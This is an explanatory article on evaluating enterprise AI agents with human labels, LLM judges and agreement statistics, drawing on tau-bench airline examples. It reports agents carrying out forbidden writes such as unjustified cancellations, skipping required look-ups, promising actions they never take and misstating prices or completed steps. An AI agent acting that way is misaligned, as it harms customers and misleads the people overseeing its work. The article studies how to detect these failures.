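# Evaluating enterprise AI agents: human labels, LLM judges, guardrails, lineage and audit trails

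## What an enterprise agent does and what an evaluation has to decide

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that a company connects to its systems so that it can answer customers, look up records and change data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes such systems as able to plan and to take autonomous actions with real-world effects. An agent can misinform a customer, as a chatbot can, but it can also change the company's database by mistake, and someone has to find that change before undoing it.

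Evaluating an agent means finding out whether it acted correctly, and companies have five ways to do this. Human labels are verdicts people reach by reading what the agent did. LLM judges are large language models (LLMs) prompted to give a verdict on the same material. Guardrails are checks that run while the agent is working and can stop an action before it takes effect. Lineage links each action or score to the data, prompts, model versions and documents behind it. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions, changes and approvals that an outsider can check for tampering.

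### Tools, policy and trace

An agent acts by calling tools. The model names a function and fills in its arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks its next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that being able to adapt over many turns makes agents useful but also harder to evaluate.

Some tools only read data. A tool call that changes stored data, such as a refund or a cancellation, is a write. The standard public example of an agent with both kinds of tools is in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can look up customers, reservations and flights. It also has six write tools, which book a trip, cancel it, change its flights, change its passengers, change its baggage, and issue a compensation certificate.

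A policy written in ordinary prose sets out when the agent may use its tools. Under the τ-bench airline policy, a customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Business-class customers may always cancel. Everyone else needs travel insurance that applies to the case, whatever their membership status. The cancellation tool will cancel a reservation even if it meets none of these conditions, so the agent has to check the facts before calling it. The software does enforce a few other rules. For example, it returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent needs the policy because common sense does not supply an airline's fare rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions, the success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, fell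 from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks.

An episode is everything the agent does to handle one request. Its trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, tool results and checks. Evaluators need the trace because the agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work under long policy documents, found that the agent's self-report was the least reliable item in the record. In some failed episodes, the agent ran the check a rule required and then acted against the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a related pattern in GPT-5: the agent told the customer it would carry out an action, the customer confirmed, and the agent made no tool call.

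### The cancelled reservation

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an episode from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer of the simulated airline wants to cancel a reservation that does not qualify for cancellation under the policy, so the agent should refuse. The agent never establishes that any of the conditions for cancelling holds, but it calls the cancellation tool anyway, the cancellation goes through, and the conversation ends politely. This is a forbidden write, meaning a write executed when the policy required the agent to hold back. The episode fails a comparison with the correct database, but an LLM judge that read the conversation passed it, perhaps because the customer got what they asked for without friction.

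Im had human annotators answer three separate questions about each episode.

- **Task:** did the agent handle the request correctly? Refusing an illegitimate request counts as handling it correctly.
- **Policy:** did the agent's behaviour stay within the written policy?
- **Commitment:** was the decision to change data right, so that a write happened if one was due and did not happen otherwise?

For the cancelled reservation, all three answers are no, but the questions are separate because their answers can differ. In an invented case, a customer asks for a refund that the company owes. The policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before refunding anything, but the agent skips the check and pays the right amount to the right person. It has handled the request correctly and the write was due, but it has broken the policy. The final database is exactly as it should be, so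 checking it would not reveal that the same agent could refund a caller who is using somebody else's order number.

The policy answer can also be yes when the task and commitment answers are both no. In an example from Im's labelling guideline, an agent confirms the correct change with the customer and then applies it to the wrong item. Im's annotators ended up judging policy compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own mistake still counted as compliant. A company that cares about identity checks would have to word the policy question to cover procedure as well as outcome.

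Real agents produce cases like the invented refund. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a matching database might not be enough, because an agent can issue a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counted such cases by running six language models as agents through 50 airline tasks, four times each. In its leading example, the customer says the booking was made that morning, and the agent cancels it without opening the reservation to check. The end state is correct if the customer is right, but a customer who misremembers the date or lies about it could get a cancellation that the policy forbids. To find these cases, the researchers turned the policy rules into code, replayed that code for every write, and searched the earlier part of the trace for a look-up that supplied the facts each rule depends on.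 Depending on the model, 8 to 17% of episodes with a write reached the correct end state without a required look-up.

Other counts are higher. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual writes instead of episodes, and reports that 25.4% of a baseline agent's airline writes and 47.6% of its retail writes in passing episodes lacked a required look-up. Cao and colleagues classed 27 to 78% of τ-bench successes as corrupt, depending on the model. Their definition is much wider, and also disqualifies an episode if the agent makes a false statement to the customer about a price or a rule. They used an LLM judge to find the violations, but also read all 131 airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% of them. Much of the spread between 8 and 78% probably comes from what each team counted. The violations also vary in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) lists some episodes with a perfect benchmark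 score in which the agent correctly wrote out "$248 + $259 = $507" itself, although its instructions required it to call the calculator tool.

### Why a live service has no answer key

A benchmark can compare databases because the right outcome is known before the agent starts. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote both the database records and the scripts from which a language model plays each customer. Each script specifies an identity, a request and enough preferences that the policy allows only one correct result. If a script allowed two results, for example because it named no payment method, they revised it and ran the task again. After the episode, a program compares the database with the correct end state, a method called gold-state scoring. For the forbidden cancellation, the correct end state is the original database, unchanged. τ-bench also checks that the agent's replies contain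 the information the customer needed.

In a live service, customers don't follow a script. The right outcome depends on what the customer wants, the policy and the state of the records at that moment, so working it out means handling the request a second time. A company can pay people to do that for a sample of episodes, but doing it for all of them would take as much labour as the agent was supposed to save.

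*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) adds a difficulty from work at Meta, where one agent system serves many merchants. The sentence "we ship to that address in three days" may be true for one merchant and made up for another. Whether the agent should ask for an order number before an email address depends on the merchant's own procedure. When an answer is missing, the merchant may never have supplied the fact, and changing the model will not fix that. An evaluator therefore needs the right merchant's documents to judge whether an answer is correct. The usual practical advice, given for example in IBM's explainer *What is AI agent evaluation?* (Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer), is to compare results with predefined success criteria where those exist and to use an LLM judge where they do not.

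Testing before release and scoring live traffic are different jobs. In a test, the company chooses the cases, knows the answers and harms nobody. It can also repeat each case, whereas a live customer usually asks once. Repetition matters because agents are inconsistent. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task on all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. However, tests contain only the situations somebody thought of, and the simulated customers who act them out make mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of 40% for the simulated retail customer, with 12% critical errors. A redesigned simulator for its telecom tasks reduced these figures to 16% and 6%.

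Live traffic tests an agent in real situations, but the agent has already changed the data by the time its work is scored. Anthropic warns that teams that discover problems only in production tend to get stuck in a loop where fixing one failure creates others. Neither testing before release nor monitoring after deployment has settled methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing as only beginning to emerge. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call the field's methods and even its vocabulary nascent.

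### Measuring the evaluator

A company without an answer key depends on an evaluator, and the evaluator makes errors too. An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer when it scores the same episode twice, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that passed every polite conversation would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would pass the forbidden cancellation every time. Im's judge came close to this. It repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with gold-state scoring on 56.2%.

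Agreement among human raters can mislead in the same way. Luo and Gao note that raters who mark nearly every conversation negative will agree closely. When they learn to spot the positives they had been missing, their agreement may drop even as their labels improve.

The usual way to measure an evaluator's validity is to compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are human verdicts after the annotators have settled their disagreements. Suppose a company has reference labels for 1,000 episodes and runs an evaluator on all of them. The counts below are invented.

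| Reference label | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct episode | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Incorrect episode | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct episodes that the evaluator accepts, here 882 of 900, or 98%. Specificity is the share of incorrect episodes that it rejects, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The other 60 incorrect episodes are false passes, the same error an evaluator makes when it accepts the forbidden cancellation.

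Overall, the evaluator is right 92.2% of the time, but a rule that passes everything would be right 90% of the time on these episodes. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, accounts for this baseline. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so the evaluator in the table scores 0.38 and the rule that passes everything scores 0. A J of 1 means no errors, and a negative J means that the evaluator passes incorrect episodes more often than correct ones. J does not change when incorrect episodes become rarer, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas the overall share of right verdicts depends on the mix of correct and incorrect episodes. Luo and Gao call J the net detection rate. Some of their metrics treat a defect instead of a success as the "positive" result, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity can also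 be used to correct a success rate measured by an imperfect evaluator.

J weights both rates equally, which a company may not want. An airline might accept needless reviews of 50 good episodes to catch a few more improper refunds. The 40% in the example is also an average over every kind of incorrect episode. An evaluator could reject most of the bookings with a wrong date and still pass every forbidden cancellation, so forbidden writes need their own row in the table.

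## Human labels: how they are made and how far they can be trusted

A person makes a human label by reading the trace of an episode and applying a rubric, a written set of questions with rules for answering them. Reference labels are first made this way. Human reading is also a large part of everyday testing. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of teams at Microsoft in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort.

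A label differs from user feedback such as a thumbs-up. The customer whose reservation the agent cancelled against the policy got what they asked for without seeing the policy or the tool calls, so even a sincere thumbs-up from them would not be evidence that the policy allowed the cancellation. Complaints help a company find episodes worth reading, but they come only from customers who notice a problem and bother to report it. Untrained raters can also be inconsistent. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, agreement on how well a reply soothed the user was 0.80 between pairs of experts and 0.27 between pairs of lay raters. The two figures come from slightly different statistics, and the lay raters were not customers of a live service, so this is only indirect evidence about thumbs-up buttons.

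A label also differs from live approval, where a reviewer decides whether an action may go ahead using only the facts known at that moment. An annotator works after the episode has ended, with the whole trace available, and cannot change what happened. The label is the annotator's interpretation of the policy and of facts such as a reservation's booking date in the database, so it can be wrong.

### Producing a label set

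A label can cover one turn, meaning a single message or tool call, or the whole episode. Annotators generally agree more easily about whole episodes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents operating desktop software had completed their tasks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (explained below), ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators looked for the step where a long failed run first went wrong. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

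The step that causes a failure is easier to identify in customer-service episodes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in τ²-bench failures (0.91 on a version of kappa for several raters). Labels that a model had drafted beforehand may have helped. The annotators reached only 0.41 on one of the labels that classify the error. A company can therefore label whole episodes and have annotators cite the message or tool call behind each "no". For the cancelled reservation, that is the call to the cancellation tool.

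The rubric has to tell annotators how to reach an answer. Under Im's guideline, they first establish what the policy permits, then check whether the preconditions held, and then compare the agent's actions with both. The guideline also has rules for situations that the three questions leave open, such as a customer who ends the conversation before the agent can act, a write that returns an error, or a transfer to a human colleague. Teams usually find these gaps in a pilot. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the standard cycle, in which several annotators label the same material, and the team measures their agreement and rewrites the guideline where they diverged. Annotators who join later first label a small set with known answers.

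The choice of episodes determines what conclusions the labels can support. A random sample represents live traffic, but if 1% of episodes contain a forbidden write, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two. Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the episodes into groups, drawing more heavily from the groups of interest, and weighting each label by the number of episodes it stands for. Im drew 120 episodes from 2,160 this way and recorded the weights. Labelling only what an automatic judge has flagged takes less work but misses the judge's false passes. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) say they did this to save labour in *Counsel*, a dataset of human verdicts on judges' criticisms, and note that it favours precision (how many flags are right) over recall (how many errors the judge finds). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows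 that labels can correct a biased judge's scores, provided that the team picks the labelled items at random and the labels are good.

Annotators then work blind, without seeing the automatic verdicts or one another's answers. Im's two annotators received the policy, the customer's circumstances, the full conversation and every write with its result. They did not see the answer key, any evaluator's verdict or which model had produced the episode. While preparing these packets, Im found that some tool results had been cut short, and regenerated all of them. Such a cut could remove the booking date on which a cancellation depends. *Annotrace* (2026) observes that the usual platforms for viewing traces, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, record and display them but lack support for structured annotation.

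### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two people who labelled the same episodes is the share of episodes on which they gave the same answer. Suppose two raters judge policy compliance in 100 episodes, with these invented results.

| | Rater B: compliant | Rater B: not compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: compliant | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: not compliant | 8 | 4 | 12 |
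| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 84 episodes, so raw agreement is 0.84. But each rater answers "compliant" 88% of the time, and two people who did that at random would often coincide. They would both answer "compliant" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of episodes and both answer "not compliant" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, which makes 78.9% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

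kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value in the example reflects how rarely the raters agreed on violations. At least one rater saw a violation in 20 episodes, but both saw one in only 4. If they had agreed on 42 compliant and 42 non-compliant episodes and disagreed on the other 16, with each rater marking 8 of those as violations, raw agreement would still be 0.84, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.68.

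Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and some prefer measures that are less sensitive to it. One is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "compliant" answers. AC1 is 0.80 for the table above. Both numbers are correct, but a company that collects labels to catch violations cares most about the 20 episodes, and AC1 overstates how well the raters did on those. The full table is more informative than either statistic.

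Im reports all three measures for the two annotators of the τ²-bench episodes.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task handled correctly | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Policy followed, first round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy followed, second round | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Decision to change data correct | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

Between the two policy rounds, the annotators met once and agreed to judge episodes by their end state, then independently relabelled all 120. Raw agreement rose, but kappa did not. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, and Im's figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 0.49 to 0.63, enough to account for the rise in raw agreement. The meeting made the annotators more lenient but not noticeably better at identifying the same violations. Im had chosen many of the episodes because automatic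 evaluators disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be higher.

Disagreements then go to adjudication. In Im's study, 62 of the 120 episodes had at least one disagreement. The two annotators met, settled every disputed answer and wrote down their reasons. Other projects use a majority vote of three annotators or bring in a third person to decide. *LongRCA Bench* excluded 60 of 1,200 episodes for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or inadequate support. Dropping ambiguous episodes gives cleaner labels, but it also makes any evaluator look better than it would on live traffic, which still includes such episodes.

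After adjudication, each episode has a single label, and nobody can tell from the label alone whether the answer was obvious or disputed. Im therefore kept the original labels, the rubric versions and the written reasons alongside the final set. A company should also record which version of the policy each label was based on. If the airline extends free cancellation from 24 to 48 hours, an old label may still be right about the old episode, but an evaluator that applies the new policy would appear to get that episode wrong.

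### Are the labels the truth an evaluator should match?

Companies usually treat the finished labels as the truth. They want an automatic evaluator to reach the verdict that a careful person would reach after reading everything, and they take the labels to record that verdict. They therefore count any disagreement with the labels as the evaluator's error. This reasoning assumes that the raters are competent, that each question has one right answer for each episode, and that the criteria stay fixed while people label.

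Raters who agree with one another are not necessarily competent. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 machine-written summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks). One LLM judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that summarised it, which made them a poor basis for comparing systems, the usual purpose of such ratings. A company that checked only whether its raters agreed would have found nothing wrong with either group.

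Lay raters may also be too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers scored replies higher than experts did, and the median agreement between the two groups was a weighted kappa of 0.33. The paper suggests that untrained raters give speakers credit for good intentions. An annotator with the same habit might pass the forbidden cancellation because the agent was polite and trying to help.

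Experts also make mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited two benchmarks for agents that turn questions into database queries. It found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those it could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD's makers had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, yet in one example the "correct" query for a question about grades 1 to 12 also counts kindergarten pupils. The audit counts ambiguous questions as errors, along with plain mistakes. When the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 agents, one agent's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first.

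The τ-bench airline tasks have similar faults, despite their makers' revisions. An answer key is in effect a label written in advance, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems. According to Princeton's page for the remaining 26, some of the faulty keys require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling. Gold-state scoring against such a key passes an agent that cancels the flight and fails one that rightly refuses. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. It also found retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when the account holds several. The highest accuracy on Princeton's leaderboards is 58.8% for all 50 airline tasks and 83.1% for the 26 clean ones, though the faulty tasks may also have been harder. Barres and colleagues have since corrected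 wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the benchmark, many of which outside auditors had found.

Even competent raters can disagree when an item has more than one correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such rating tasks indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Suppose an airline's travel insurance covers cancellation "for health reasons", and a customer wants to cancel because her child is ill. If the policy does not specify whose health counts, a rater could defend either yes or no when asked whether the cancellation complies with it. A rubric that accepts only yes or no forces each rater to pick one, and people and language models may pick differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When they do, the usual agreement score counts the model's choice as an error.

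Guerdan and colleagues measured the effect with five commercial language models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge ranked best by the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the judge they would have chosen after allowing for several correct answers. They suggest instead letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" that raters must use whenever both answers seem reasonable. An airline can also rewrite the unclear rule, which helps the agent too.

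Some texts are more ambiguous than others, and disagreement between language models can help identify them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another on 93% of texts where language models agreed, but on only 60% of texts where the models disagreed. A company could therefore run several models over its unlabelled episodes and send those on which the models disagree to more annotators. It would still need people to label the rest, because models can share a mistake. For example, they might all miss that an agent politely cancelled the wrong reservation.

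People's grading criteria can change as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common this was, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. The researchers called this criteria drift and described the problem as circular, because people need criteria to grade but discover their criteria by grading.

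Drift also affects annotators who answer a fixed question. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled whether they found certain turns of phrase in research papers annoying, and 80 items came up a second time without notice. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them and the other on 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers also rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which both annotators labelled on a different day. Judging prose is more subjective than applying an airline policy, but any labelling team can test its consistency with hidden repeats, which take little effort.

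The annotators in Im's study also needed new rules, even though they had a policy document. During adjudication, they had to decide what the agent should have done when a customer fully confirmed a change and then ended the conversation before the agent made it. They decided that the agent should still have made the change, so the commitment answer was "no" in all seven such episodes. The rule is sensible, but another pair of annotators could have decided the opposite, which would have reversed an evaluator's score on those episodes.

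These findings justify treating labels as measurements with their own error. When an evaluator contradicts a label, someone should reread the episode before counting the contradiction against the evaluator. Reporting results separately for episodes on which the annotators agreed from the start also helps, because a wrong verdict there is much stronger evidence of a bad evaluator than one on a disputed episode.

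### Annotators who see a machine's verdict first

Because traces are long, teams may want to show annotators a model's draft verdict and ask them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 410 crowdworkers to test how this affects the labels. In the main experiment, workers read short excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

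Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When workers could see GPT-4's picks, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19 when workers saw suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its help, although its answers were the same in both cases.

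The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent 54 seconds on each excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The excerpts were short, so drafts might save time on a long trace. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that specialists may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, and that the themes in their study were deliberately open to interpretation. But policy compliance left plenty of room for interpretation too, judging by Im's kappa of about 0.3.

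Suppose a company is measuring an LLM judge, and the judge passes the forbidden cancellation and gives a plausible reason. An annotator who has read that reason may pass it too. The false pass then counts as a correct verdict and raises the judge's measured specificity. Blind labelling prevents this because the annotator's errors at least don't come from the judge.

Shared suggestions also inflate agreement between annotators. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft labels for coding agents' traces, then had two people review and finalise each one. It reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, which are not comparable with Im's because both reviewers started from the same draft. Seeing other people's scores can have a similar effect. The experts in Narayanan's dataset rated the summaries twice, the second time with their colleagues' scores in view. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's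 alpha (a relative of kappa), rose from 0.41 to 0.71. In the first round they agreed less than the crowdworkers, who reached 0.49.

Machine help is less risky after annotators have given their own answers. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to review finished labels, and human experts decided on everything it flagged. On BIRD Mini-Dev, 83% of its flags were right, and it found 41.6% more faulty examples than an earlier review by human experts. A company can do the same by collecting blind labels first, then showing annotators the LLM judge's objections and recording any change as a second label.

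### What labels cost

Blind labelling is expensive because somebody has to read the entire trace. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took about 20 minutes per τ-bench episode and 30 minutes per data-science coding episode. They were only checking errors that a judge had already flagged, so labelling without those flags would probably take longer. *MAADBench* (2026) compares the cost of several sets of labelled agent traces at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. In one set, a first annotator spent 35 minutes on each trace and four others checked it for 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 minutes and about $38. Another set took 27.5 minutes and about $9 per trace. Staff who know an airline's policy well enough to apply it will often cost more than $20 an hour.

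If each episode takes 20 minutes to label, two annotators would need a combined 80 hours to each label the same 120 episodes, not counting training and adjudication. For 1,000 episodes they would need 667 hours. A company could save time by having one annotator label everything and a second label only a random sample. If the second annotator labelled 30% of the episodes, the share that *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used, the 1,000 episodes would take 433 hours. The company could still estimate agreement from the 300 double-labelled episodes, but mistakes in the other 700 would mostly go unnoticed.

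## LLM judges: how they work and where they err

An LLM judge can read every episode for a small fraction of what human labels cost, which is why companies use judges despite their errors. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define a judge by its inputs and output:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing being evaluated, such as an agent's episode. C is everything else the judge receives, such as the rubric, the company's policy or notes on the right answer. The output ŷ is the verdict, which can be a pass or fail, a score, a choice between two candidates or a written critique. In this basic form the judge has no other evidence, so it has to guess any fact missing from both x and C, or decide without it.

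### One judgment of the cancelled reservation

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for an LLM judge used on customer-service episodes. The prompt contains a summary of what the user wanted, the agent's tool calls and reasoning, its replies, the whole conversation, and one grading note, a sentence stating something the agent should have done. The judge must justify its grade before giving it, using C for complete or I for incomplete. If the log contains no relevant tool call, the judge must answer "incomplete", however good the agent's reply was. This rule would catch an agent that promises an action but never carries it out.

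For the cancelled reservation, the transcript shows a polite conversation, and the tool log shows a successful cancellation but no look-up that established grounds for it. A judge may pass the episode if the rubric's only criterion is whether the agent handled the request correctly.

With the policy in its prompt, the judge can reach the right verdict, but it still has to find the cancellation rule, identify the facts the rule depends on, and detect that the agent never established them. With the grading note "the agent should not cancel this reservation", the judge only has to check for a cancellation call.

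A judge's stated reason helps a person check its verdict, but the reason can also be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user told it to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the cereal in the shopping cart and stopped. The judge marked the attempt as a success and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

### Choosing the question

A yes/no question suits the airline example because the policy either allowed the cancellation or did not. On a scale from 1 to 5, an episode in which the agent was polite but broke the policy might get a 3, and someone would have to decide whether a 3 is a pass. Lù and colleagues tested a judge that rated episodes from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as success. Experts agreed with 52.5% of its passes, compared with 67.7% for a yes/no judge that used the same language model, although the two judges also received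 different information about each episode.

Scales make more sense for qualities that come in degrees, such as tone, but the choice of numbers affects the result. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares ten models' ratings of sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales, with every score converted to a range of 1 to 7. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave smaller errors than the two coarser scales.

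A judge can also compare two candidates and choose the better one. This helps in choosing between two versions of an agent that worked on the same test case, but a live episode usually has no counterpart to compare it with. A preference also does not show that either candidate is acceptable, because a judge that must choose will prefer one version even if both cancel the reservation.

One broad question, such as whether the agent handled the request correctly, leaves the judge to work out the criteria. Chong and colleagues ask about each grading note separately, repeat each question several times and take the majority answer. Separate questions also show which step failed, but ten notes with three repetitions each require 30 calls to the judge for one episode.

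Narrow questions do not help if they are the wrong ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested a judge that used a model to break the user's instruction into sub-goals and then checked each one. A simple judge that used one broad question was 3 to 13 percentage points more accurate, depending on the language model. The two judges also processed screenshots differently, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. But a list of sub-goals that a model derives from the customer's request could easily leave out the airline's conditions for cancelling. Chong and colleagues instead derived their notes from the benchmarks' answer keys.

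### Judges that can look things up

The judges described so far read only what they are given. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge cannot confirm that a database has changed if the log does not show it. For example, a cancellation tool might report success while the reservation stays active.

An evidence-seeking judge can query systems before it decides. You et al. describe the process as a loop in which the judge chooses a check, adds the result to its earlier findings, and either runs another check or gives a verdict. For the cancelled reservation, it could look up the booking time, cabin class and insurance in the booking record. It would need the record as it stood when the agent acted, since the record might have changed afterwards. It would also need read-only access, so that the evaluation could not change customer data.

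When You et al. compared five evidence-seeking or multi-step judges on three benchmarks, the extra checks improved verdicts in some cases but not others. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, so they give little information about whether it can find a missing booking date. Looking up evidence also takes more calls and time, so a company might reserve it for episodes in which the agent writes data.

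### How often judges agree with people

*AgentRewardBench* tested judges on agents that use web browsers for tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and managing IT requests. Six experts labelled 1,302 episodes from five benchmarks. Lù and colleagues ran 12 LLM judges without an answer key and measured each judge's precision, the share of episodes it passed that the experts also passed. The best judge reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were wrong. It passed 83.1% of the episodes that the experts considered successful.

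The benchmarks' own scoring rules made the opposite error. Their precision was 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of successful episodes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the right park.

The judges' errors were large enough to change which agent looked better. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. A judge based on GPT-4o put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. The judges also checked for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, the category closest to a forbidden write. Experts agreed with only about 7% of the cases flagged by a judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The text under review can also influence a judge. For example, the judge may accept an agent's false statement that it has completed a step.

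Later judges did better on a similar task. Wang and colleagues collected 931 episodes in which agents operated Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled them, with two to four people on each episode, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. The researchers then ran six judge designs on five language models, again without an answer key. The best combination, which used Gemini 3 Flash and up to 48 screenshots per episode, agreed with the final labels on 90.9% of episodes. The judge design from *AgentRewardBench*, adapted for phones, reached 82.8 to 89.3%.

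*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* gave its judge grading notes. For an agent running on GPT-5, Cohen's kappa between the judge and people was 0.84 on τ²-bench airline tasks and 0.92 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as setting reminders. These figures come from only 42 and 31 grading notes, from ten episodes each. For agents running on three other models, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Chong and colleagues counted the judge as correct whenever the human answer was "ambiguous", which raises agreement.

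In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges even more help. The judges received a difficult exam question, a model's answer and the verified correct answer, and decided whether the model was right. Average accuracy was 96.5% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers treated the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed. They settled only 47 of the 600 items by hand.

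| Study | What the judge knew about the right answer | Agreement with the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Only the user's instruction | Precision up to 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Only the user's instruction | Accuracy up to 90.9% |
| Chong and colleagues | A note on each required step | Kappa 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | The verified answer | Average accuracy 96.5% |

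### Why the results differ so much

Judges in the table seem to do well when they are given the right answer. With a grading note, the judge compares the episode with a decision somebody else has made instead of having to make the decision itself. This would explain much of the gap between the first row and the last two, but the second row is a clear exception, so other differences must matter too.

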